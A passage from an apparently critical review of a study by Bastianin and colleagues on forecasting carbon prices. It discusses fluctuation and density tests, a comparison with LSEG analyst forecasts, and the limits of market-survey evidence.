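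Bastianin and colleagues also run fluctuation tests, which compare the one-factor and two-factor models with a no-change forecast, an autoregression and the baseline over moving windows of 19 and 25 months. The factor models were significantly better than the no-change forecast at horizons of three and twelve months in late 2020 and part of 2021. Their relative accuracy then declined, and by the end of 2022 they were often worse than the benchmarks, especially at short horizons. The one-factor model usually did better than the two-factor model, but it rarely beat the autoregression at one month.

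The density test results are similar. In the right tail, the one-factor model often improved on the autoregression and the baseline at one and three months, but results were weaker at twelve months. In the 2024 version, these comparisons were significant at all three horizons.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem. A 19-month window contains only about one and a half separate twelve-month periods. The window centred on December 2020 runs from March 2020 to September 2021, so it covers the pandemic slump and the start of the steep price rise. Any model that forecast growth was bound to beat a no-change forecast in the second half of that window, even if it had found no signal in the economic data. The study also makes 18 such comparisons of squared errors for each window length, and the critical values allow for searching over time but not over models, benchmarks and horizons.

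The decline came last, so a user in September 2023 would have had to decide whether the models would work again as they had in 2021. The test can't show whether they would. Averaging the small models' forecasts didn't prevent the decline.

### Experts and market surveys

The study also compares its one-factor model with forecasts by the carbon team at the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), a financial data company. This is a useful comparison, because companies pay for such forecasts. LSEG forecasts the nominal price for particular calendar years, so the time to the target shrinks as the year goes on, while the model always forecasts twelve months ahead. The researchers therefore combine two LSEG forecasts:

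twelve-month forecast = (k/12) × forecast for this year + ((12 − k)/12) × forecast for next year

Here k is 12 in January and 1 in December. If in April, when k is 9, LSEG forecast €80 for this year and €100 for next year, the combined forecast would be 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 100 = €85. This approximates what LSEG's analysts would have forecast for the following April if asked, so part of any error may come from the conversion.

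LSEG's forecasts were very close to the no-change forecast, and the errors of the two had a correlation of 0.95 between January 2015 and May 2023. The one-factor model followed the steep rise of 2021 and 2022 more closely than LSEG did, but LSEG was closer to the outcomes in late 2022 and 2023.

In the 2024 version, the model had smaller errors than LSEG in 15 of 19 cases. If the cases were independent and the two forecasters equally good, the model would do better in at least 15 only 1% of the time. But the 19 forecasts overlap and nearly all cover the same price rise, so the number of independent cases is closer to four or five. The 2026 version omits the count. For that version, the researchers fitted the model directly to nominal prices, whereas in 2024 they had forecast the real price and added an inflation forecast. Bastianin and colleagues fairly describe the comparison as qualitative.

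The survey evidence is even more limited. LSEG asked traders, companies and other market participants for their price expectations in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and 60 to 119 people answered each year. The 2020 survey offered only three answers: below €25, about €25 and above €25. Someone who expected €30 and someone who expected €60 would have ticked the same box, so we can't derive a density from the survey for the upper tail, where the outcome fell.

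The survey respondents and the model both forecast prices that were too low for 2021 and 2022 and close for 2023. The price in March 2021 was outside the model's 95% interval, and the price in April 2022 was in the right tail but inside the interval. A perfectly calibrated model would miss at least once in three independent tries 14% of the time, so the miss is not strong evidence that the model's intervals are too narrow. The two prices that fell inside are not strong evidence that the intervals are wide enough, either.
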